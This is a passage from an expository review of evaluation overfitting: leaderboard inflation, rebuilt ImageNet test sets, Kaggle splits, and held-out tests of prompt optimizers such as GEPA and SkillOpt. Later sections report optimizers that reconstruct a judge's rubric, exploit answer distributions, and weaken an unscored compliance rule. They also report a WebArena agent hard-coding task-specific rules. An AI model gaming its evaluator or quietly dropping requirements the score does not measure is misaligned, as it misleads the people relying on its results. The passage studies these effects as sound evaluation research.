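In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejects the 100-point figure. LMArena says the original plot only showed the largest of several draws from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen. Singh and colleagues, however, describe a simulation of individual battles scored with the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, produced inflation of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

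The formulas from earlier sections support the operators on this point. After 3,000 votes in even matches, the standard error of a score is about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{3000}}\approx 6.3\text{ points},$$

if there are no ties and the opponents' scores are known. The best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 14 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13. Luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points with that many votes.

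A gain that large requires real differences between the variants. For the best of 10 to score 100 points above average, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the noise. By Hu and Tang's formula, only about 1 point of the gain would then be luck. For a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, about 3 points would be luck.

The two sides are therefore largely measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, distinguishes choosing a better variant from choosing a lucky score, and argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable for a developer deciding what to release, but a reader who wants to know which company builds better models can be misled even if every score is accurate, because one company may have picked the best of 27 variants while another submitted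 its only version.

### What new votes remove

Because the Arena keeps collecting votes, the part of a winner's score that is due to luck should shrink after release. The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under a policy published in September 2025, LMArena marks any score from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy also allows every developer to test several variants, as far as the site's capacity permits.

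New votes act as a held-out set only if the site scores them separately from the old ones. If it pools 3,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, an inflation of 11 points falls only to about 6.6. A score from the new votes alone would remove the inflation but would be noisier.

New votes also don't undo adaptation to what the site's users like. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test with prompts from the Arena. The Arena's operators reply that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. If the gain did carry over to human votes, it would be a real improvement on this kind of prompt, and new votes of the same kind would confirm it. The models showed little benefit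 on other tasks of interest.

Most benchmarks have a fixed set of items and no stream of new votes to correct an inflated score. A developer can run SWE-bench Verified on 30 versions of a harness and submit only the highest-scoring one, and that score will stay inflated by the selection.

### Rebuilt test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The best-known evidence on reusing a test set for years comes from image classification and predates prompt tuning. For almost ten years, researchers had developed models against the same test images from two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of published models on them.

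Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed:

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
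| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts. Written for accuracy, with $S$ and $S'$ as the old and new test sets and $D$ and $D'$ as the populations they come from, the split is

$$A_S-A_{S'}=(A_S-A_D)+(A_D-A_{D'})+(A_{D'}-A_{S'}).$$

The fall in accuracy from the old test set to the new one has three parts: inflation from tuning on the old set, any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and sampling error in the new set. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, so sampling error is about one point at most and can't explain a fall of 11 points.

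The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. Each point of improvement on the original test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test. If tuning had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from.

Harder images would explain both the fall and the stable ranking. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose, each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. Harder images lower every score without changing the order. For example, the same increase in difficulty could lower one model from 80% to 69% and another from 75% to 63%. The gap widens slightly, from 5 points to 6, because the same increase lowers accuracy less for models closer to 100%.

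Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool to see how much the choice of images matters. They had asked several people whether each image showed its supposed subject. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test for the set with the most agreement, and 12 points lower for a set matched to the original level of agreement. Small decisions in collecting data can therefore change average accuracy by 14 points.

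The matched set also produced the main result. If agreement fully captured difficulty, scores on that set should not have fallen. Recht and colleagues still consider a difference in difficulty the most likely cause of the drop. They acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not show up in a comparison between models.

### Kaggle's private test sets

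Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, avoids the problem of differences in difficulty by randomly dividing each test set into two parts. Participants see their score on the public part throughout the competition, but the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

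Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points and about as often negative as positive. The five competitions with larger differences all had either small test sets or a split that wasn't random. An average over all submissions can hide inflation at the top, so they also examined the best 10% of submissions in each competition. In the most popular competitions, the public scores of these submissions were at most about one point too high.

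The size of the test sets explains much of this. One competition had 24,532 submissions, 59,657 public test items and accuracies around 55%. If all the submissions had been equally good and independent, the best public score would have been only about 0.8 percentage points too high. With the same number of submissions and test items, the majority-vote attack described earlier would gain about 20 points if the labels were yes-or-no. The competition results fit the ordinary winner's curse well and rule out anything close to the adaptive worst case.

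Deliberate tuning on the public score can still mislead. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle particle physics challenge in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, which had a sharp peak that the private score lacked. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

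Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but they want broader evidence before recommending it generally.

### How similar models protect a test set

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue that similarity between models also helped the old benchmarks hold up. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. This happened on 85% of images, compared with 62% expected if the models' mistakes had been independent.

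When models agree this often, the gaps between their scores and their true accuracy must be similar, so if one model's score is close to its true accuracy, the others' must be too. Standard bounds ignore this overlap and add up the models' risks of a large error as if they were separate. For ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% probability that about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, all have scores within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

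This is the same effect that makes 50 correlated prompts behave like a few independent ones, but it gives limited protection. If equally accurate models disagreed on 15% of images instead of 38%, the inflation from choosing the best would fall by a little over a third. Mania and colleagues also prove a better bound for adaptive reuse, but it applies only if a small set of representative models covers everything the developer might try. Their ImageNet measurements were of models chosen in advance.

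### Does the reassurance extend to prompts?

Much of the reassurance from public leaderboards depends on large test sets, which people tuning prompts rarely have. The next table gives the expected inflation in the best score among 100 equally good candidates when each pair disagrees on 10% of the items.

| Test or selection set | Items | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.25 points |
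| Minimum suggested by Roelofs and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.5 |
| OPRO's GSM8K training sample | about 260 | 3.5 |
| Selection set for the deep-research agent described earlier | 24 | 11.4 |

The last figure is probably too high, like the earlier ones for 20 items. Still, a search that would do almost no harm on ImageNet can produce most of a reported gain on a typical selection set.

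Similarity between prompts doesn't make up for the difference. The table already assumes that two prompts agree on 90% of the items, more than the ImageNet models did. Prompts for the same model can agree even more often, but to match the inflation on ImageNet, they would have to disagree on only about 0.04% of 200 items, which is far less than one item.

Prompt optimizers can also receive more detailed feedback than Kaggle participants, who get one number for each submission. GEPA's rewriting model reads transcripts of individual attempts and can put information about an item directly into the prompt. If those transcripts come from the selection set, as can happen in DSPy, the search has much more information it can overfit to. Hu and Tang found little extra inflation from repeated rounds, but their programs read mistakes from a separate pool of items, so the experiment doesn't test this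 case.

The stable ImageNet ranking also offers limited reassurance about prompt tuning. The models' accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, and gaps of several points are easy to reproduce with thousands of images. The last rounds of a prompt search often compare candidates that differ by only a point or two on a few hundred items. These candidates are more like the leading group on SWE-bench Verified, where 13 entries have no clear order.

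### Evidence from language benchmarks

One early test of reuse on a language leaderboard gave an ambiguous result. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a search engine benchmark that ranked systems on 5,793 public queries and also ran them on 45 private ones. The system ranked first on the public queries came third or fourth on average in resampled versions of the private set, depending on the metric. Overfitting could explain this drop, but with only 45 queries, even the best system would often miss first place.

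The 2026 results from Xu and colleagues cover many more language benchmarks, but their split-half check can't detect reuse, because developers could have tuned on both halves of a public benchmark before it was split. An entry that adapted to all 500 tasks would do equally well on either half. A rebuilt benchmark with new tasks could detect this adaptation, as the new ImageNet set was meant to do.

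Even then, a lower score on new tasks would be hard to interpret. The new tasks might be harder, or the model might have seen the old ones in training. An evaluator could isolate the effect of tuning by running the same model on the old and new tasks with both the seed prompt and the tuned prompt. Either cause should lower both prompts' scores by similar amounts. If the tuned prompt's score drops clearly more, the extra drop is a reasonable estimate of how much tuning on the old tasks overstated the gain.

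## Whether the gains of prompt optimizers hold on fresh data

A prompt optimizer usually picks the prompt that scores best on a few dozen to a few hundred items, and logs its gain over the seed prompt on those same items. Measuring how much of that gain is real requires running both prompts on items the search never used. Several groups have done this for specific optimizers.

The concern predates most of those optimizers. In few-shot learning, a model learns a task from a handful of examples, but researchers had often chosen the prompts using many more labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho chose prompts using only the few examples given to the model. On average, their two selection methods did slightly better than a random choice and far worse than selection on a large held-out set. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work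 had substantially overestimated what models can learn from a few examples.

Yang and colleagues set no validation items aside by default, and they found that instructions optimized with OPRO overfit. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they searched for instructions using a fifth of each task's items, and training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. Most of the instructions still beat human-written ones on the test items. The gap shows how much training accuracy overstated the instructions' test accuracy, but it doesn't show how much the gain over the seed instruction was overstated.

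### Gains that shrink

Hu and Tang measured both quantities for GEPA and MIPROv2. The small model Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. They gave each optimizer 256 training items and a validation set whose size they varied, then scored the returned prompts on 600 held-out items. They ran every version with five random seeds.

With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 metric calls (one call scores one item once), GEPA's prompt for TREC scored 38.8 points higher than the seed prompt on the validation items, but 19.2 points higher on held-out data. On 16 items, a gain of 38.8 points is about six more correct answers, and a real gain of 19.2 points would account for about three of them. On Banking77, the gain was 18.8 points on the validation items and 1.2 on held-out data. On GSM8K, where the model already scored 95%, the validation gain was 6.2 points,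 or one more correct answer, but the prompt scored 0.9 points below the seed on held-out data. With 256 validation items, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

The small validation set didn't make GEPA's prompts worse. When Hu and Tang raised the budget to 2,250 calls, the held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation items, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. Scoring a candidate on a small set takes fewer calls, so GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 items and only 9 with 256. The wider search apparently made up for the noisier choice. But the gain reported with 16 items was now 26.5 points too high. A developer who cares only about the prompt could reasonably use the small set, as long as the reported gain is measured on other items.

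MIPROv2 gave a different result because its pool of proposed instructions was largely the same with both validation sets, so more validation items could only improve the choice among them. On TREC, the held-out gain was 11.4 points with 256 items. With 16 items it was 5.8 points, although the reported gain was about 11.3. On Banking77 with 16 items, the reported gain was 5 points, but the prompts scored 1.6 points below the seed on held-out data.

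Hu and Tang also compared these results with their formula for the overstatement expected from a single choice among many candidates. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount. They point out that GEPA already selects on the validation set while building its pool, because it uses validation scores to decide which candidates to rewrite. Their own simpler programs showed little sign of an extra effect, so it may depend on how much an optimizer uses the scores during the search.

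None of this shows that GEPA's published gains are too high, because Agrawal and colleagues measured them on separate test sets. *SPLICE* reprints some of these gains for GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA's prompt raised accuracy from 49.3% to 59.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. On PUPA, a test of rewriting private queries before another model sees them, it raised the score from 78.6 to 94.5. Prompts from two other optimizers in the same comparison, TextGrad and OptoPrime, scored 2.7 and 4.0 points below the starting prompt on AIME. Each loss is about one problem, since the competition has only 30.

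*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports 17 runs in which a new optimizer returned an edited prompt. GPT-5 wrote the prompts, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 Mini did the tasks. Each run used 14 to 32 validation items. The average gain was 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, so about two-thirds of the validation gain carried over to test items, although the paper also gives the share as 61% in places. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs. Test accuracy rose in nine of those and fell by one item in the other three.

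The winner's curse can't explain all of that shrinkage. Each run had at most three rounds with one new prompt per round, so there was little to choose from. Eight runs just returned the last prompt, with no selection. By the paper's figures, those eight gained about 7.8 points on validation items and 3.4 on test items, a larger drop than in the other nine. One possible reason is that the optimizer received the validation items, with their answers, from the second round on. With so few runs and such small sets, chance could also have produced the difference.

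The third case, from *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, is a GEPA-tuned agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Its reward is 0 for a wrong answer and up to 1 for a right one, depending on the quality of its citations. The average reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 validation tasks and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the 500 held-out tasks, where the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.051 to 0.107. Two further runs with other random seeds gave validation gains of 0.290 and 0.147 and held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The held-out gain is therefore well established, but across the three runs it averaged about half the validation gain.

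Selection and ordinary sampling error are enough to explain the first run's overstatement of 0.123. The held-out results imply that the difference between the two prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.32 from task to task. With seven equally good candidates and 24 tasks, the winner's measured gain would exceed its true gain by about 0.06 on average, which is half of the overstatement. The other half is about one standard error of a single comparison on 24 tasks.

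### An answer key that earned nothing

Training questions paired with their answers and sources make up 52% of the words in one of the two parts of the research agent's winning prompt and 39% in the other. To test whether this apparent memorization had raised the score, the researchers ran the seed and winning prompts on the same 24 training questions. The winning prompt scored 0.090 higher than the seed, close to its held-out gain of 0.079. The share of answers that passed the correctness check was 0.92 with both prompts.

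They also wrote 96 new questions about the training topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics whose answers appeared in the prompt and 0.154 on the others. If the prompt had helped by supplying answers, the gain should have been larger on the topics it covered. However, each group had only 48 questions, and the agent tried each question once.

The answer key probably added nothing to the reward because the agent already found most of the answers, and the rest of its reward depended on citations. Memorized answers can matter a great deal when the answer is the whole task. In a diagnostic experiment, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* gave its optimizer the test examples as feedback, and accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the optimizer didn't see them. A long list of copied facts in a prompt is therefore suspicious, but only a test can show whether it raised the score.

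### Two runs with the same reported gain

Some reported gains disappear on new items. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and a second optimizer, SkillOpt, on two locally run models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt edits a separate document of advice, called a skill, instead of the prompt. The model reads the skill with every task, and SkillOpt keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. The tasks were HotpotQA, with 500 held-out questions, and the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, with 250.

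On MATH-500 with DeepSeek, the reported gain was 6.0 points for both SkillOpt and GEPA. SkillOpt's figure counts exact matches with the answer key, while GEPA's is a composite score that also rewards the right format and completed calls. Most of GEPA's gain remained on held-out problems, where the composite rose by 4.4 points and exact matches rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. With SkillOpt, exact matches on held-out problems rose by only 0.4 points.

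Giummarra and colleagues estimated how large a gain luck alone could have produced in each run. Let $\sigma_\Delta$ be the standard deviation, across items, of the difference between the winner's mark and the seed's. If none of $k$ candidates is truly better than the seed, the best of them will still appear better on $n$ items by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

GEPA scored 3 candidates on 100 items, with $\sigma_\Delta=0.231$. SkillOpt tested 20 edits on 50 items, with $\sigma_\Delta=0.240$. The two noise scales are

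$$\frac{0.231}{\sqrt{100}}\sqrt{2\ln 3}\approx 0.034,\qquad \frac{0.240}{\sqrt{50}}\sqrt{2\ln 20}\approx 0.083 ,$$

or 3.4 and 8.3 points. GEPA's gain of 6.0 is well above its noise scale, while SkillOpt's gain of the same size is below its own.

The two figures fall to 2.0 and 6.3 points when the exact values of $\kappa_k$ replace the square-root approximation. Giummarra and colleagues also ran a simulation that doesn't need the approximation, and its medians were almost the same, at 1.9 and 6.2 points. In that simulation, luck produced more than 4.9 points in one GEPA search out of 20, and more than 9.8 points in one SkillOpt search out of 20.

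Even these figures are probably too high, because the simulation ignores the error that all the candidates share through the seed. If that shared error makes up half of the variance, the expected gains from luck are about 1.4 and 4.5 points. GEPA's gain still stands out from what luck would produce, but SkillOpt's does not.

SkillOpt's edits raised the skill's score from 78% to 84% on the selection set, but only from 85.2% to 85.6% on the held-out set. Comparing only the final scores would miss this difference, because the edited skill scored no higher on the selection set than on the held-out set. The selection items may have been harder, which would lower both selection scores and hide the effect of selection.

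A noise scale is a warning sign, but it can't predict whether a gain will hold. On MATH-500 with Qwen, SkillOpt again reported a gain of 6.0 points on 50 items, but this time accuracy on held-out problems rose by 3.6 points, compared with 0.4 before. The 3.6-point gain isn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Losses on HotpotQA

Neither optimizer improved on the one-line seed prompt for HotpotQA. With DeepSeek, GEPA's reported gain was 1.3 points, below its noise scale of 3.8, and the held-out score fell by 0.8. With Qwen, GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged.

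SkillOpt's skills lowered the held-out score. With DeepSeek, it accepted one edit out of 20 because the edit raised the selection score by 0.8 points, but the held-out score fell by 6.2 points. That score measures how many words the answer shares with the key. The new skill instructed the model to keep qualifiers in its answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This probably helped on a few selection questions whose keys contained the qualifier, but it made answers longer on many others. In the simulation, that much searching typically produced a gain of about 6 points by luck, so a gain of 0.8 was very weak evidence for the edit.

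With Qwen, SkillOpt raised the selection score by 15.6 points, from 62.0 to 77.6, but the held-out score fell by 3.2. Selection noise is a poor explanation for this gain, even though the result looks like the most extreme case of overfitting in the study. If the noise was similar to that in the DeepSeek run, luck should produce a gain of more than 9.1 points in only one in 20 searches.

The edited skill scored almost the same on the selection set (77.6) and the held-out set (78.9), but the starting scores were far apart. The starting version scored 62.0 on the selection set, while the baseline scored 82.2 on the held-out set. This 20-point gap is more than five standard errors, so something other than the choice of questions must have lowered the starting version's score. The cause may be a difference between the baselines. On the selection set, SkillOpt started from a prompt with a one-line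 skill attached, while the held-out baseline had no skill. If that difference explains the gap, much of the 15.6-point gain on the selection set came from correcting a bad starting point that wasn't part of the held-out comparison.

The size of the loss also varied between runs. In an earlier run of the same experiment, SkillOpt's held-out score on HotpotQA was only 0.3 points below the baseline. Giummarra and colleagues ran one search for each combination of model, task and optimizer, plus a second round for Qwen, so their results reflect particular searches more than the optimizers in general.

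### Strong starting points leave mostly luck

GEPA's large held-out gain on TREC came from starting with a weak prompt. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from the best prompt it had already found. With 16 validation items, the reported further gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the held-out gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the held-out gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

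The *SPLICE* experiment described earlier had a similar outcome. The winning prompt scored 59.9% on validation items but only 56.3% on test items, almost the same as the seed prompt.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, report no significant gain from any of four kinds of optimizer on strong reasoning models, with one exception discussed below. On a financial analysis task, for example, GEPA changed the score of Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. But by default they used only 5 examples to develop prompts, 8 to choose between them and 20 to test the result. So few examples give an optimizer little information for improving a prompt. Yang and Li also treat any gain within 0.01 as noise, based on repeated runs of the same prompt. Those runs measure how much a score varies from run to run, but not how much it would vary with a different set of 20 test items.

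Their larger tests are more informative. On 190 held-out questions from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science, five versions of the prompt scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, a difference of about three questions. In 28 attempts, GEPA accepted no rewrite. The model solved all 60 AIME problems, so no optimizer could have improved its score there.

### When gains survive

A gain is most likely to hold up when changing the prompt's text alone could still bring a real improvement. In Hu and Tang's programs, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence seed raised held-out accuracy on TREC. Across their tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. The first rewrite therefore often brings nearly all of the real gain, while later rounds mostly add chances for a prompt to score well by luck.

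In a pilot on HotpotQA, Giummarra and colleagues started from a carefully written prompt. GEPA returned it unchanged after 1,290 metric calls, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its own proposed edits. For the main study, they used one-line seed prompts so that the optimizers would have something to improve. That is a sensible way to study optimizers, but a developer who already has a decent prompt should expect smaller gains than such studies report.

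Much of what a weak seed prompt lacks is instruction about the form of the answer. Giummarra and colleagues examined the held-out MATH-500 problems on which GEPA's prompt changed DeepSeek's result. Eighteen answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously reached its 4,096-token limit without giving a final answer that the scorer could read. In the other six, its answer had been equivalent to the key but in a different form, such as 106 instead of 106 degrees. They found no case where the new prompt visibly corrected the model's reasoning.

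These gains hold up because the same failures recur on new items. A model that runs out of tokens on one problem in 20 will probably do so on fresh problems too, and one clear instruction can prevent most of those failures. The 5.6-point gain is useful to anyone who needs a finished answer in a fixed form, but it is not an improvement in mathematical ability.

The source of the gain is less clear for Qwen. With GEPA's prompt, Qwen solved 22 held-out problems that it missed with the baseline prompt, and missed three that it had solved with the baseline. Only one call timed out under each prompt, so timeouts don't explain the difference. The records aren't enough to determine whether Qwen's reasoning improved.

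The runs in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* partly fit this account. Two of its benchmarks depend heavily on following a procedure: IFBench checks whether an answer obeys stated constraints, and PUPA requires the model to remove private details from a query. The four runs on these benchmarks gained an average of 16.7 points on validation items and 16.4 on test items. Three other runs, on AIME and a legal task about whether evidence is hearsay, gained 12.7 points on validation items but lost 1.1 on test items. The contrast is suggestive, but the grouping was not planned in advance, and the test sets had only 30 to 49 items.

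Yang and Li classify headroom similarly, arguing that a new prompt can fix format and protocol errors but can't supply missing knowledge or raise the output limit. When they cut the output limit to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and none of their six methods improved it.

The kind of feedback an optimizer receives may also affect whether its gains hold on fresh data. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the optimizer normally received a separate comment on each aspect of a citation, such as whether the link worked and whether the source supported the claim. The resulting prompts raised the score on 120 held-out tasks by 0.075. When the optimizer received only a single number, the held-out score fell by 0.021, even though the validation score rose by 0.040. Each version had only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

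With detailed feedback, the optimizer mostly found rules that a person could have written, such as making one claim per citation and checking that the cited page supports it. The researchers removed the memorized answers from the winning prompt and kept only these rules. On 100 held-out tasks, the shortened prompt gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. Neither the 0.047 gain nor the 0.036 difference between the two prompts was statistically significant.

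### Finding good prompts or avoiding bad ones

A validation set can help an optimizer by stopping a bad rewrite from replacing a good prompt, or by picking out the best of several rewrites. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*.

The optimizers in this study use a language model to criticize failed answers and then revise the prompt. Developers sometimes call the criticism a textual gradient, by analogy with the gradient used to adjust a model's weights in ordinary training. In the simplest version, each new prompt replaces the old one without a check. In the validated version, the optimizer writes three new prompts at each step, scores them on 50 validation items, and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current prompt.

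In the main experiment, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three reasoning benchmarks, validation did not significantly improve performance on test items. This is weak evidence against validation, because Melcer and colleagues ran each validated version only five times. In a later experiment, validation clearly helped on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. In that experiment, a second model acted as a critic and gave the optimizer its feedback.

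They then varied the number of new prompts per step in that setting. With one new prompt, validation can only block a bad rewrite, and they found no significant improvement over the unchecked version (p = 0.44). With five, the improvement was clear (p = 0.0014). So the benefit seems to have come mainly from finding good prompts. Hu and Tang's result that stricter acceptance rules didn't improve whole runs is consistent with this. But choosing among more candidates per step also increases the winner's curse, so the validation score becomes less trustworthy as the prompts improve.

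Another result shows that some optimizers learn little from individual questions. When Melcer and colleagues gave the optimizer wrong answers to the training questions, test accuracy did not fall significantly. They ran each unchecked version 30 times, so they would probably have noticed a large loss. They think the optimizer mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short, and rarely uses anything specific to one question.

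Melcer and colleagues also continued the search for 100 steps on the same 30 training questions. Training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after the first, whereas Yang and colleagues saw OPRO improve over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt. Their experiment doesn't show fit to the training questions increasing with more steps, but it also doesn't rule out a winner's curse in the validation scores.

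### Gains that survive for the wrong reason

A gain can also hold up on fresh items without the work having improved by as much. The exception in Yang and Li's results is a case of this. On the financial analysis task, GEPA raised the held-out score of a model served as gpt-6 by 0.14, according to the paper. (The two scores it prints, 0.7039 and 0.8914, differ by 0.19.)

The new prompt contained much of the judge's scoring rubric. It limited summaries to two templates that matched the scoring criteria, required the model to cite metrics, and included the warning "violations score zero". GEPA had not been given the rubric, but inferred its rules from feedback that listed each failed answer's score on each criterion.

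Yang and Li attribute about 0.035 of the gain to this reconstruction and about 0.105 to better instructions for the task. The split is rough, because with 20 test items a difference of 0.035 is smaller than one standard error unless the effect varies very little between items. Testing on fresh items can't expose the part due to reconstruction, whatever its size, because the same judge marks them.

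Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the rubric reflects what users of the analysis need. If they need one of the two templates, the optimizer has found an unstated requirement, much as GEPA learned the answer format on MATH-500. If only the judge rewards the templates, the extra points are worthless.

The kind of detailed feedback that revealed the rubric here also helped the research agent's gains transfer, so withholding it would sacrifice that benefit. Developers can instead have a different judge score the final prompts. The research agent's prompts were scored this way on 12 held-out tasks, with a model from another company as judge. The gain was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original judges. Twelve tasks are very few, but the result gives no sign that the gain came merely from fitting the prompt to its original judges.

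Using a different judge won't reveal that a prompt exploits the mix of items. In one of Melcer and colleagues' runs, the best prompt for Web of Lies stated that every puzzle has a definite answer, although "unknown" is sometimes correct. Most of the model's "unknown" answers were wrong, so forbidding them raised accuracy. The rule came from a critic that had marked an "unknown" as wrong even though one character's honesty couldn't be determined. The gain holds on any test set with the same mix of answers, but would shrink or reverse on one with more undecidable puzzles.

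An optimizer can also remove or weaken a requirement that the score doesn't measure. *SPLICE* added a rule to a sentiment task: the model must escalate any text mentioning "film" or "movie", which affected about a quarter of the examples. Following the rule lowered the accuracy score. Versions of the optimizer that could edit the rule scored about 10 points higher on accuracy than a version that couldn't, but about 17 points lower on a measure that also counted compliance. An instruction not to edit the rule didn't protect it. Even when the rule's text stayed in place, compliance fell from 96.5% with the seed prompt to 66.8%, so other changes to the prompt had weakened the rule's effect.

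### Reported and held-out gains side by side

The table lists each search's gain over its starting prompt in percentage points, ordered by selection set size. The research agent's rewards appear on a scale from 0 to 100. For GEPA on MATH-500 with Qwen, the first gain is in the composite score and the second is in exact matches, so only their direction is comparable.

| Study and run | Selection items | Gain on selection set | Gain on held-out set |
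|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang: GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Hu and Tang: GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Hu and Tang: GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Hu and Tang: GEPA restarted, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Hu and Tang: GEPA restarted, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Hu and Tang: MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| Hu and Tang: MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*: average of 17 runs | 14–32 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
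| *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*: GEPA, average of 3 runs | 24 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Giummarra and colleagues: SkillOpt, MATH-500, DeepSeek | 50 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues: SkillOpt, MATH-500, Qwen | 50 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Giummarra and colleagues: GEPA, MATH-500, DeepSeek | 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues: GEPA, MATH-500, Qwen | 100 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Giummarra and colleagues: GEPA, HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 100 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
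| Giummarra and colleagues: SkillOpt, HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 100 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| Giummarra and colleagues: SkillOpt, HotpotQA, Qwen | 100 | 15.6 | −3.2 |
| Hu and Tang: GEPA restarted, TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Hu and Tang: GEPA restarted, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

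## Pipelines and agent harnesses tuned on the benchmark that scores them

The optimizers in the previous section mostly changed instructions and worked examples. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, also depends on its tools, its memory and the code that controls when it continues or stops. Newer optimizers rewrite all of these, a process researchers call harness evolution. The optimizers' developers often score the result on the same tasks that guided the search.

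### What a search over code can fit

A harness is a program, so it can store far more about a benchmark than a prompt can. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, point out that a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Such a table would be obvious in the code, but other shortcuts are harder to see. The paper's example is STeP, which then led the leaderboard of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP contained hand-written rules for those tasks. For instance, it opened a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding "/user/" and the name to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. The rules suited STeP's developers, who wanted to handle known tasks reliably, but its score of 35.8% is weak evidence of how it would do on other websites.

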